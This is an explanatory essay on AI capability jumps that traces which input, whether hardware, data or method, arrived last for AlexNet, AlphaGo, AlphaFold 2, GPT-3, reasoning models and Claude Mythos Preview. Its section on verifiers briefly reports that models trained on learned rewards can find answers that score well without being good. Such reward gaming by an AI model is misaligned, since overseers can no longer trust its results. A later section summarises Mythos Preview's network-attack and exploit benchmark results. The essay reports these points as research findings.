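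In this invented case, a jump is twice as likely soon after a new dataset, but more than half of the jumps come at other times. A forecaster who predicted a jump in any particular year after a release would be wrong 96% of the time. Someone who studied only the 12 successes that followed a release would see a short lag in every case and learn none of these figures.

The researchers would repeat the comparison for new methods and new hardware, and for combinations of new datasets, methods and hardware. If the missing-input explanation is right, a new dataset should raise the chance of a jump much more when a suitable method and enough hardware already exist. Testing this would take a lot of data. Even with 1,000 task-years, a difference as large as the one in the table would arise by chance a little under one time in ten. That figure assumes the task-years are independent, which they probably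 aren't, because the same chips and methods affect many tasks at once.

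## Case histories from vision, Go and protein folding

AlexNet in image recognition (2012), AlphaGo in Go (2016) and AlphaFold 2 in protein structure (2020) are unusually well-documented breakthroughs. In each case, researchers measured how the results changed when they removed a component or used less data. We can therefore ask both which input arrived last and whether the result would have been possible without it.

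### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that had an annual contest from 2010. A program had five guesses to name the object in each picture, choosing from 1,000 categories. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong. The figures below come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014).

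| Year | Best top-5 error | Second-best team |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 7.3% |

The runner-up in 2012 did slightly worse than the winner in 2011, so without AlexNet the contest would have shown no progress that year. But the jump is modest when measured in years. The lowest error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4, which is almost four years' progress in one. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore puts the discontinuity at three years. The estimate rises to four years if the trend is fitted to the logarithm of the error rate, and to six if it is fitted to the reciprocal. Two earlier contests are too few to show which trend is right.

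AlexNet's 2012 result also looks like the start of a faster trend. The lowest error rate in the annual ImageNet competition fell by 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013 and 43% in 2014. By 2013, most teams had switched to AlexNet's kind of network. Grace noticed the same pattern in superconductors.

A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture so that it can recognise a feature wherever it appears. Researchers train it by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each parameter contributed to an error.

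| Input | Available from | Lag to autumn 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 | 23 years |
| Graphics chips that are easy to program for other work | 2007 | 5 years |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 3 years |
| Rectified units, a simpler kind of artificial neuron | 2010 | 2 years |
| Fast, flexible GPU code for deep convolutional networks | January 2011 | Under 2 years |
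| Dropout, a way to reduce memorisation | July 2012 | A few months |

### Would AlexNet have worked earlier?

Training AlexNet would certainly have failed in 1989. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates that the training run took 6.5 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations. Even at a sustained 100 million operations a second, a reasonable speed for a desktop computer in the late 1990s, the run would have taken about 200 years.

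Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training AlexNet took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which were sold for gaming. The textbook's estimate for an ordinary processor of the time is well over a month, but it could have been much longer. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) found in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* that a GPU trained their largest networks more than 60 times as fast as an ordinary processor. At that ratio for each card, AlexNet would have taken nearly two years on one processor. A team might have managed one such run, but not the many trial runs needed to find a good design.

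The work of Cireşan and colleagues is also the best evidence that hardware was not the last input to arrive. They trained deep convolutional networks on GPUs, including the GTX 580, in January 2011, about twenty months before AlexNet's win. They set records on three small image datasets and wrote that such networks seemed to be the best image recognisers "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size", and ImageNet already existed. Later in 2011 a group of their networks won a traffic-sign recognition contest with an error rate of 0.56%, half that of human volunteers and a sixth that of the best method without neural networks, according to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). Schmidhuber was on the team, but the contest had independent competitors and a fixed test.

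GPUs alone didn't produce the jump either. The University of Amsterdam's team, which won the 2011 contest for locating objects in ImageNet pictures, trained a conventional classifier on a GPU.

So why did it take another twenty months? Krizhevsky and colleagues added several new elements and measured most of them separately.

| Element | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Rectified units | A small test network learned six times as fast |
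| Second GPU, allowing a wider network | 1.2 points off the top-5 error |
| Normalising the neurons' outputs | 1.2 points |
| Overlapping the regions that each summary covers | 0.3 points |
| Averaging five networks | 1.8 points |

If the four effects on the error rate simply add up, AlexNet without any of them would have scored about 21%, still five percentage points ahead of the runner-up. The second GPU was therefore useful but not necessary to win. Rectified units are harder to judge. If training without them had taken six times as long, it would have lasted about a month, and Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older kind of neuron.

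Dropout seems to have mattered more. At each training step it switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers, so the network cannot rely on particular combinations of them and memorises less. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, tested it on an earlier version of the network. They counted only the first guess, which gives higher error rates. The network got 48.6% of pictures wrong without dropout and 42.4% with it. The best published rival got 45.7% wrong, so the network beat it only with dropout.

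The last input to arrive was therefore a new method, dropout, but its effect was to make the available data go further. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that even 1.2 million training pictures were too few to train 60 million parameters without overfitting, so they also added shifted and mirrored copies. A larger labelled collection might have reduced the overfitting too. They did try more data in one experiment, where first training a slightly deeper network on all 15 million ImageNet pictures cut the error of a single network from 18.2% to 16.6%. That network still used dropout, so we can't tell from the experiment whether more data could have replaced it.

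ImageNet itself looks hard to do without. Earlier labelled collections mostly had tens of thousands of pictures, whereas *ImageNet* (Deng, 2009) introduced one with 3.2 million. Getting that many labels depended on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a then-new online market for small tasks. Fairness and Machine Learning's *Datasets* puts the workforce at about 49,000 people in 167 countries.

People may build a dataset because they expect a method to work, but ImageNet's timing was fairly independent of the prospects of neural networks. Neural networks were out of fashion in 2008, and Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton was hardly thinking about them. This makes it easier to believe that the data helped cause the jump.

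### Small datasets while computing was scarce

It is hard to develop a method on a large dataset if each trial takes a week. *How small is big enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025) argues that the much smaller CIFAR-10 dataset let researchers improve convolutional networks before they could run many experiments on ImageNet.

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories. Students at a summer school in 2008 did much of the labelling, following a plan by Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Vinod Nair. The dataset was about the same size as MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, so researchers could take networks that already worked on digits and test them on natural images.

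AlexNet's input has 49 times as many numbers per picture as CIFAR-10's, and its training set has 24 times as many pictures, so one pass through CIFAR-10 involves roughly 1,200 times less data. Cireşan and colleagues could train the same design up to 15 times from different random starting points, which showed them whether an improvement was real or due to chance.

Yoshua Bengio told Souza and colleagues that work on CIFAR-10 had produced tricks for training deeper networks, which Krizhevsky then applied to ImageNet. Rob Fergus, who helped organise the labelling of CIFAR-10, was not sure that AlexNet would have happened without the dataset. These are recollections made long afterwards by people close to the project, but the AlexNet paper supports them. It reports a sixfold speed-up from rectified units on CIFAR-10 and a check of its normalisation scheme on the same dataset.

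The rest of Souza and colleagues' evidence is less relevant to timing. In their survey, 76% of 295 respondents called CIFAR-10 very or extremely important to deep learning, but the survey went only to people whose papers mentioned the CIFAR datasets. A statistical analysis of 28,393 papers links CIFAR-10 to later citations, but that link is only weak evidence on whether AlexNet would have come later without the dataset.

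If the interviews are right, a method can improve on a small dataset while larger inputs are still missing, which the fixed-proportions model leaves out. That would explain how AlexNet could follow soon after large-scale training became practical. Such datasets may shorten the lag after the last large input arrives, and until it does, outsiders can watch their records.

### AlphaGo

Go programs improved a great deal after 2006, when Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays out many quick games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that have done best so far. In 2014 Coulom told *Wired* that beating a top professional without a handicap might take another ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

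AlphaGo combined tree search with two convolutional networks. The policy network suggests promising moves, and the value network estimates who is winning.

| Input | Available from | Lag to October 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a board game by self-play | 1992, in backgammon | 23 years |
| Large online collection of strong players' games | About 2000 | 15 years |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | 9 years |
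| Easily programmable GPUs | 2007 | 8 years |
| Deep networks that predict expert moves well | December 2014 | 10 months |
| A value network accurate enough to guide the search | 2015 | Under a year |

Records of human Go games had been available for years, and Sutskever and Nair had trained small convolutional networks to imitate Go experts in 2008. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) used a much deeper network, which predicted 55% of expert moves. Between 2008 and 2014, GPUs had become faster and researchers had learned from AlexNet how to train deep networks.

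*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo learned. The policy network first trained on about 30 million positions from 160,000 human games, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. When DeepMind trained the value network on the human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million new games by self-play and trained the network on one position from each. This made the two errors almost equal, at about 0.23.

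So even the first AlphaGo depended on computer-generated data, which required hardware to produce. The three stages of training used 50 GPUs for roughly a month in total, equivalent to about four years on a single GPU.

DeepMind also measured how much each part added to the program's strength. It used the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

| Program | Elo rating |
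|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine with eight GPUs | 2,890 |
| The same without the value network | 2,416 |
| The same without quick playouts | 2,177 |
| AlphaGo with one GPU | 2,181 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |
| Crazy Stone, Coulom's program | 1,929 |

Without the value network, or with only one GPU to play on, AlphaGo would still have been well ahead of Crazy Stone but would probably have lost to Fan Hui, who was rated 2,908. Beating a professional in 2015 therefore required the value network, although an older combination of methods would already have produced a jump over earlier programs. The match version used 176 GPUs and reached a rating of 3,140, with the extra machines adding 250 points.

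AlphaGo ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for neural networks, when it played Lee Sedol. The version that beat Lee was about 600 rating points stronger than the one that beat Fan. In DeepMind's tests, going from 64 GPUs to 280 added only about 230 points, so larger networks and better self-play data probably made up much of the difference. Google did not announce the TPU until May 2016, so an outsider tracking chips for sale could not have used its arrival as a warning.

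### AlphaGo Zero and the end of human games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) removed human games from the training data in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero is given only the rules and starts by playing random moves. At each turn it searches ahead, and the search usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The network then learns to predict the search's move and the eventual winner, which makes the next search stronger.

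After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. This showed that records of human games were not necessary to reach that level. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. The self-taught program overtook it within a day, despite being worse at predicting human experts' moves.

Computation had replaced the missing data. If an average game lasts 200 moves and each move takes 0.4 seconds, 4.9 million games take over twelve years to play one after another. Finishing them in three days requires playing about 1,500 at once. The elasticity of substitution between hardware and human data was very high for Go because the rules let a computer generate any number of games and also act as a verifier, determining who won each one. Computers had no comparable rules for labeling ImageNet's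 photographs.

Network design was among the last inputs to arrive for AlphaGo Zero. It used residual networks, a 2015 invention that makes very deep networks easier to train, and these added about 600 Elo points in DeepMind's tests. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The training procedure was also new, though another group reached much the same idea independently. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) appeared before AlphaGo Zero and applied the procedure to Hex, a simpler board game. Simultaneous invention suggests that by then the idea was not very hard to find.

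A later program gives some idea of how much hardware was needed. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which overtook a leading copy of DeepMind's approach after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about a fiftieth of the computation. Those GPUs were perhaps 10 to 80 times as fast as AlexNet's, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. A thousand of AlexNet's cards, which a large company could have bought in 2012, could therefore have done the same training in roughly one to seven weeks.

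With hindsight, a superhuman Go program might have been possible several years before AlphaGo, which supports the view that a new algorithm caused the jump. But finding a method can take much more hardware than running it. Wu knew that self-play worked and had DeepMind's method to improve. Researchers in 2012 would have had to discover that method by trial and error, and each failed attempt would have taken weeks on a thousand GPUs.

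### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so researchers have long tried to predict it from the amino acid sequence. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested predictions against structures that experimenters have not yet published. Its main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures how much of the chain is in the right place.

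For the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was about 40 or lower from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's score came only about a year earlier than the trend from 2016 to 2018 would predict, but more than ten years earlier than a trend starting in 2006 would.

| Input | Available from | Lag to late 2020 |
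|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known structures | 1971, with about 140,000 entries by 2018 | 49 years |
| Using correlated mutations to find which amino acids touch | 1994, reliable by about 2011 | 26 or 9 years |
| The transformer | 2017 | 3 years |
| Third-generation TPUs | 2018 | 2 years |
| BFD, a database of over two billion protein sequences | About 2019 | 1 year |
| AlphaFold 2's architecture | 2020 | 0 years |

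Both versions of AlphaFold compare related protein sequences from many species to learn which parts of the chain are close together. This works because when two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. The first AlphaFold used a convolutional network to predict distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then found a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 is trained as a single system that passes information back and forth between the aligned sequences and a map of amino-acid pairs. It outputs a three-dimensional structure directly, then feeds that structure back in to refine it.

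New structures can't explain AlphaFold 2's gain over the first AlphaFold. The first AlphaFold trained on structures available by March 2018, and the published version of AlphaFold 2 trained on those released by the end of April 2018. Six weeks of additions to an archive nearly fifty years old would have made almost no difference.

Sequences are a more serious candidate. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reran the 2020 contest without some of the databases. The average score fell by 0.4 points without BFD, by 0.7 without MGnify, a similar collection, and by 6.1 without either, because each could largely substitute for the other. A few proteins lost more than 20 points. Accuracy also fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, while sequences beyond about 100 helped little. Recent sequence data was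 therefore essential for some proteins, but for most the older databases were already large enough.

Jumper and colleagues also removed parts of the architecture one at a time. Most removals reduced accuracy only modestly, which suggests that no single change accounts for the improvement over the first AlphaFold. The largest loss came from removing both the refinement loop and the component that processes positions in space.

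The strongest test came from outside DeepMind, when Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and retrained it on smaller sets of structures. Trained on 10,000 protein chains, about 7.6% of the full set, the model was nearly as accurate as when trained on all of them. With 1,000 chains, it still scored higher than the first AlphaFold's median in the 2018 contest, though the two models were tested on different proteins.

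The Protein Data Bank held 10,000 structures by about 1999, but the OpenFold experiment doesn't show that the architecture could have worked twenty years earlier. Its random sample came from the modern archive, which is more varied than the 1999 archive, and each chain kept its modern set of related sequences. The hardware was modern as well. AlphaFold 2 trained for about eleven days on 128 TPU cores, and matching their peak speed would have taken roughly 5,000 of the graphics cards used to train AlexNet. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for each core, so the network would probably not have fitted without major changes.

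All the inputs to AlphaFold 2 except its architecture were in place by 2018 or 2019, and other groups had access to the same public data. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a new method being the last missing input, and DeepMind took only about two years to find it.

### How much the order of arrival means

On these dates, a method came last in all three cases, the opposite of the order in Wissner-Gross's six-case table. Much of the difference arises because he dates methods by their founding papers, while these histories also include each late refinement. A research paper nearly always contains something new, so a detailed enough list will nearly always end with a method. The order means more when someone has removed the last item and measured how much performance fell, as Hinton and colleagues did for dropout.

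Even then, the new methods came soon after the hardware or software they needed. AlexNet came less than two years after fast GPU code for deep networks, and AlphaFold 2 came about two years after the hardware that trained it. These short gaps fit Byrnes's first school, in which researchers soon find good methods once their hardware and data allow it. KataGo is evidence for the other school, because a fiftyfold reduction in training compute was still possible after DeepMind had finished its work on Go.

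The cases are also not fully independent. AlexNet's success led Go researchers to deep convolutional networks, and DeepMind built both AlphaGo and AlphaFold. A shared cause, such as cheap GPUs or one unusually capable and well-funded laboratory, could explain more than one of them. All three are famous successes, like Wissner-Gross's six cases.

Each jump had a public precursor that a forecaster could have seen. The GPU-trained networks of January 2011 came about twenty months before the jump in vision, the Go move predictor of December 2014 about ten months before the jump in Go, and the first AlphaFold, in 2018, about two years before the jump in protein folding. To know how far to trust such signs, a forecaster would also have to count the promising small-scale results that never led to anything larger, which case histories leave out.

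## Case histories from language and reasoning models

Language models' abilities grew in several steps between 2017 and 2026, rather than through a single breakthrough like AlphaGo's. The missing input, whether hardware, data or a new algorithm, was not always the same. There is less evidence about the more recent steps because companies have largely stopped publishing how they train their best models.

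### From the transformer to GPT-3

Before 2017, most leading translation and language systems were recurrent networks such as the LSTM. These networks update an internal summary of the text after each token, so they can't process the 500th token until they have finished the 499th. A GPU can do thousands of calculations at once, but a recurrent network leaves much of it idle unless the developer trains on many passages in parallel, which takes more memory.

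The transformer, which a team mostly from Google published in June 2017, uses attention instead of a running summary. Attention calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. During training the computer already has the whole passage, so it can make these comparisons for every token at once, as a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very well. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length.

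Attention was about three years old in 2017, and researchers had already added it to recurrent networks. "Attention Is All You Need" removed the recurrence, which allowed parallel processing during training. Like the speed-up from FlashAttention, the benefit of parallel processing doesn't count towards a compute-equivalent gain.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text | Training compute (FLOP) |
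|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer, largest version | June 2017 | 213 million | Up to 36 million pairs of translated sentences | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT | June 2018 | 117 million | About 7,000 books | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | Not published |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Training compute rose about 14,000-fold in three years, or roughly 25-fold a year. Chips improved far more slowly. The V100, the chip used to train GPT-3, came out in 2017, and a thousand of them, each sustaining 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, could have trained the model in about four months. By OpenAI's estimate, training AlphaGo Zero in 2017 took roughly half as much compute as GPT-3.

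The hardware for GPT-3 therefore existed almost as soon as the architecture did, but developers lacked a good reason to spend millions of dollars training a language model. GPT and GPT-2 provided some evidence that larger models kept improving, and in January 2020 OpenAI published formulas that related a model's loss to its size, data and compute. Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in the company the year before. Compute was the limiting input after 2017, as one would expect from the finding in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that it mattered more than better methods over the decade. But the shortage was of money and confidence, as with the Paris Gun, so someone who tracked only the chips for sale would have expected GPT-3 too early.

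Text was plentiful because a language model, unlike a translation system, can learn from text in a single language. The non-profit Common Crawl had been archiving web pages since 2008. Most of those pages were poor, so OpenAI used a program to select the ones most like carefully chosen text, which reduced 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The final collection held about 500 billion tokens, and GPT-3 trained on only 300 billion.

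OpenAI had this surplus partly because it mistakenly trained too large a model on too little text. Under the later Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been to train a 51-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. OpenAI had collected only half that much text, so it would have run short if it had followed this rule.

Whether GPT-3 was a capability jump depends on the measure. Its loss continued the smooth trend of smaller models, but it got 80% of three-digit additions right, compared with less than 10% for a version with 13 billion parameters.

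### How a verifier trains a model

OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI did not explain in detail how it trained o1, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simplest version, R1-Zero, starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and repeats four steps.

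1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a maths problem, and writes 16 attempts.
2. A verifier scores each attempt. In maths it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. The model also earns credit for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format.
3. The training program converts each score r into an advantage, A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation), using the mean and standard deviation of the 16 scores.
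4. It adjusts the parameters so that the words in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Limits on each adjustment keep the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

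This makes the starting model very important. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, only 1.6% of its groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. R1-Zero's base model began with an average score of 15.6% on AIME, an American maths competition. If it solved a problem at that rate, 93% of groups would contain at least one success.

After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score was 77.9%, or 86.7% when it took the most common of 16 answers. Nobody had shown it how to reason at length, but its answers grew longer and it began to check its work. Partway through the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, which caused a small jump in accuracy without any change to the method.

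### What was missing before 2024

Step 4 is a policy-gradient method, a family that goes back to REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. DeepSeek used GRPO, a much newer variant that takes less memory and computation than its predecessor, PPO. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used PPO because it was the most stable, but their informal impression was that GRPO and REINFORCE performed similarly. This suggests that the latest variant was not essential.

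Researchers had also been training language models on problems with known answers since at least 2022, though the gains soon stopped. Part of the advance may have been a decision to rely on verifiers instead of a reward model that has learned people's preferences, as in training from human feedback. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that learned rewards are approximations, so the model in training can find answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning tasks for this reason.

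The reinforcement learning needed little compute. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, generating and learning from them took around 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or half a percent of the compute used to train the base model.

The base model took about ten times as much compute as GPT-3, but much smaller models can learn to reason too. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, which has three billion parameters, responds well to reinforcement learning. It was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took about as much compute as GPT-3. A laboratory in 2020 could therefore have carried out the training run, though it probably could not have obtained the data. Alibaba used larger models to write some of Qwen's training text, and those models needed a great deal of compute themselves.

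The best evidence that data mattered comes from experiments in which the same training works on one base model and fails on another. Gandhi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size that Meta released in the same month. They trained both on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both started with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at 30%.

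Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either. When Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples with these habits, it caught up with Qwen. Examples with the right habits and wrong answers worked just as well, but blank filler of the same length did not help. Further training on web pages about maths, selected and rewritten to include more of these habits, also closed the gap.

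Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, found a similar difference on maths problems. Llama gained little from reinforcement learning and often produced endless repetition. Wang and colleagues then trained it on another 20 billion tokens before applying reinforcement learning. One collection of maths pages helped a lot, but a lower-quality one barely did. With 220 billion tokens, about 2% of what Meta had originally used, Llama matched Qwen. Standard tests of the base model often didn't show the benefit, so an outsider running them could have missed that the model was ready for reinforcement learning.

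Some of Qwen's advantage on maths tests isn't real. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that rewarding a maths version of Qwen at random raised its score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama gained little or got worse. The test may have been in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that some Qwen models start with artificially low scores because the format of the questions doesn't suit them. Neither problem is likely to explain the Countdown results, since the experiment with wrong answers and blank filler changed only Llama's habits.

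*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that Llama also improved little with a later training recipe, which raised its MATH-500 score from 43.6% to 46.8%. The experiment started with a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, because the base model followed them unreliably.

Reinforcement learning may mostly make existing abilities more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on maths tests, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. The reinforcement-trained versions solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. If this also holds for larger models, much of what looked like a sudden new ability in 2024 had been building up in base models for some time.

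A suitable base model was therefore necessary, and its data mattered more than its size. But base models may not have been the last input to arrive. The models of 2023 may already have been good enough, in which case the delay came from finding the recipe. Running DeepSeek's procedure on those older models would help settle this. Only OpenAI knows which input came last for o1, because it has not published the base model, the problems or the compute it used. DeepSeek's quick success shows that at least one other company already had the necessary inputs, although it also knew that the approach worked.

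### A tenfold gain on some tasks

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have matched the gains from reasoning training. They fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their test scores, then used it to estimate how much compute a model like GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about ten times. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

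At the 4.5-fold annual growth of frontier training runs, a tenfold gain equals about a year and a half of growth. The estimate is rough because it depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model came from. It also combines the effects of better training and longer answers. In Anthropic's Claude models, reasoning training and extra thinking time contributed about equally, and the extra thinking made answers 10 to 20 times longer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this kind of advance can't really be expressed as a gain in efficiency.

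The gain also varied by task. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection showed essentially no improvement, and models improved little at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that models improve more on tasks where a program can check the answers, though they found exceptions.

### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen 90% faster since April 2024 than before. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, puts the rates at about 8 points a year before that date and 15 afterwards. Since the reasoning model o1-preview didn't come out until September 2024, either the April date is imprecise or something else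 had already started to speed up progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of trend predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, though several accelerating curves did nearly as well. Those three measures mostly cover maths and programming, where verifiers are easy to build. On the fourth, models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

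In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year on this broad index and other models by 6. When o1-preview appeared, the reasoning line was about 4.7 points above the other line, or roughly nine months of progress at the older rate. That jump mattered less than the lasting increase in the rate of progress, which also occurred in image recognition after AlexNet.

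This index shows no sign of a second acceleration. Extending the reasoning line gives a score of nearly 166 for mid-September 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 that month.

### Environments as paid training data

A single new recipe could explain the step in 2024, but a lasting increase in pace requires a continuing supply of some input, which may be training environments. An environment consists of a simulated setting where a model can use tools and take many actions, a task, and usually a verifier. Developers use environments to train agents, which are models that carry out long tasks such as fixing software or booking travel. Beren Millidge describes exact copies of sites such as Amazon and Airbnb, and simulated browsers, terminals and file systems. Developers also buy recordings of people performing the tasks.

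Selling training data has become a large business. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the sellers, each have annual revenue of around a billion dollars. Epoch AI's Anson Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments. He also notes that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

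OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it started with a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training. GPT-5 came out five months after GPT-4.5 and scored 12 points higher on Epoch's index, so total training compute was not what limited progress in this case. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from training environments, because OpenAI hasn't published how many it used or how it divided compute between the stages.

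Reinforcement learning environments would be hard to use as a warning of a capability jump. ImageNet had a public release date, but companies order environments privately and add them continuously. They also buy more because reinforcement learning has already worked, so the spending is partly a result of the 2024 jump.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic held back a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly tests of whether a model can exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

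Epoch could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the increase may have come from people searching harder. In curl, a heavily checked networking program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

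Some of the headline results also exaggerate the jump. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, but *How good is Mythos?* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had already come very close. Still, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above its earlier trends. In February, it had estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI doesn't know whether the two models mark a new trend.

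General ability rose too. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that its version of Epoch's index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier trend ends. The range is wide because the faster period contains so few models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the index rose about eight points in the two months after Opus 4.6. That gain would previously have taken six months, so by that estimate the model was four months early. A reader's comment on the piece puts the model 5.8 points above the earlier trend, which also implies that it was roughly four months early.

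Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help. It considered the details too sensitive to publish but shared more of them with outside reviewers. "Research" could mean a new architecture, better data or a way to train larger models, so Anthropic's account doesn't show which input was missing.

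In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the main cause was a renewed ability to make models bigger. After accounting for size and elapsed time, he sees no break in the trend. His explanation is compatible with Anthropic's account if the research made a larger model practical. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published the model's size or training compute.

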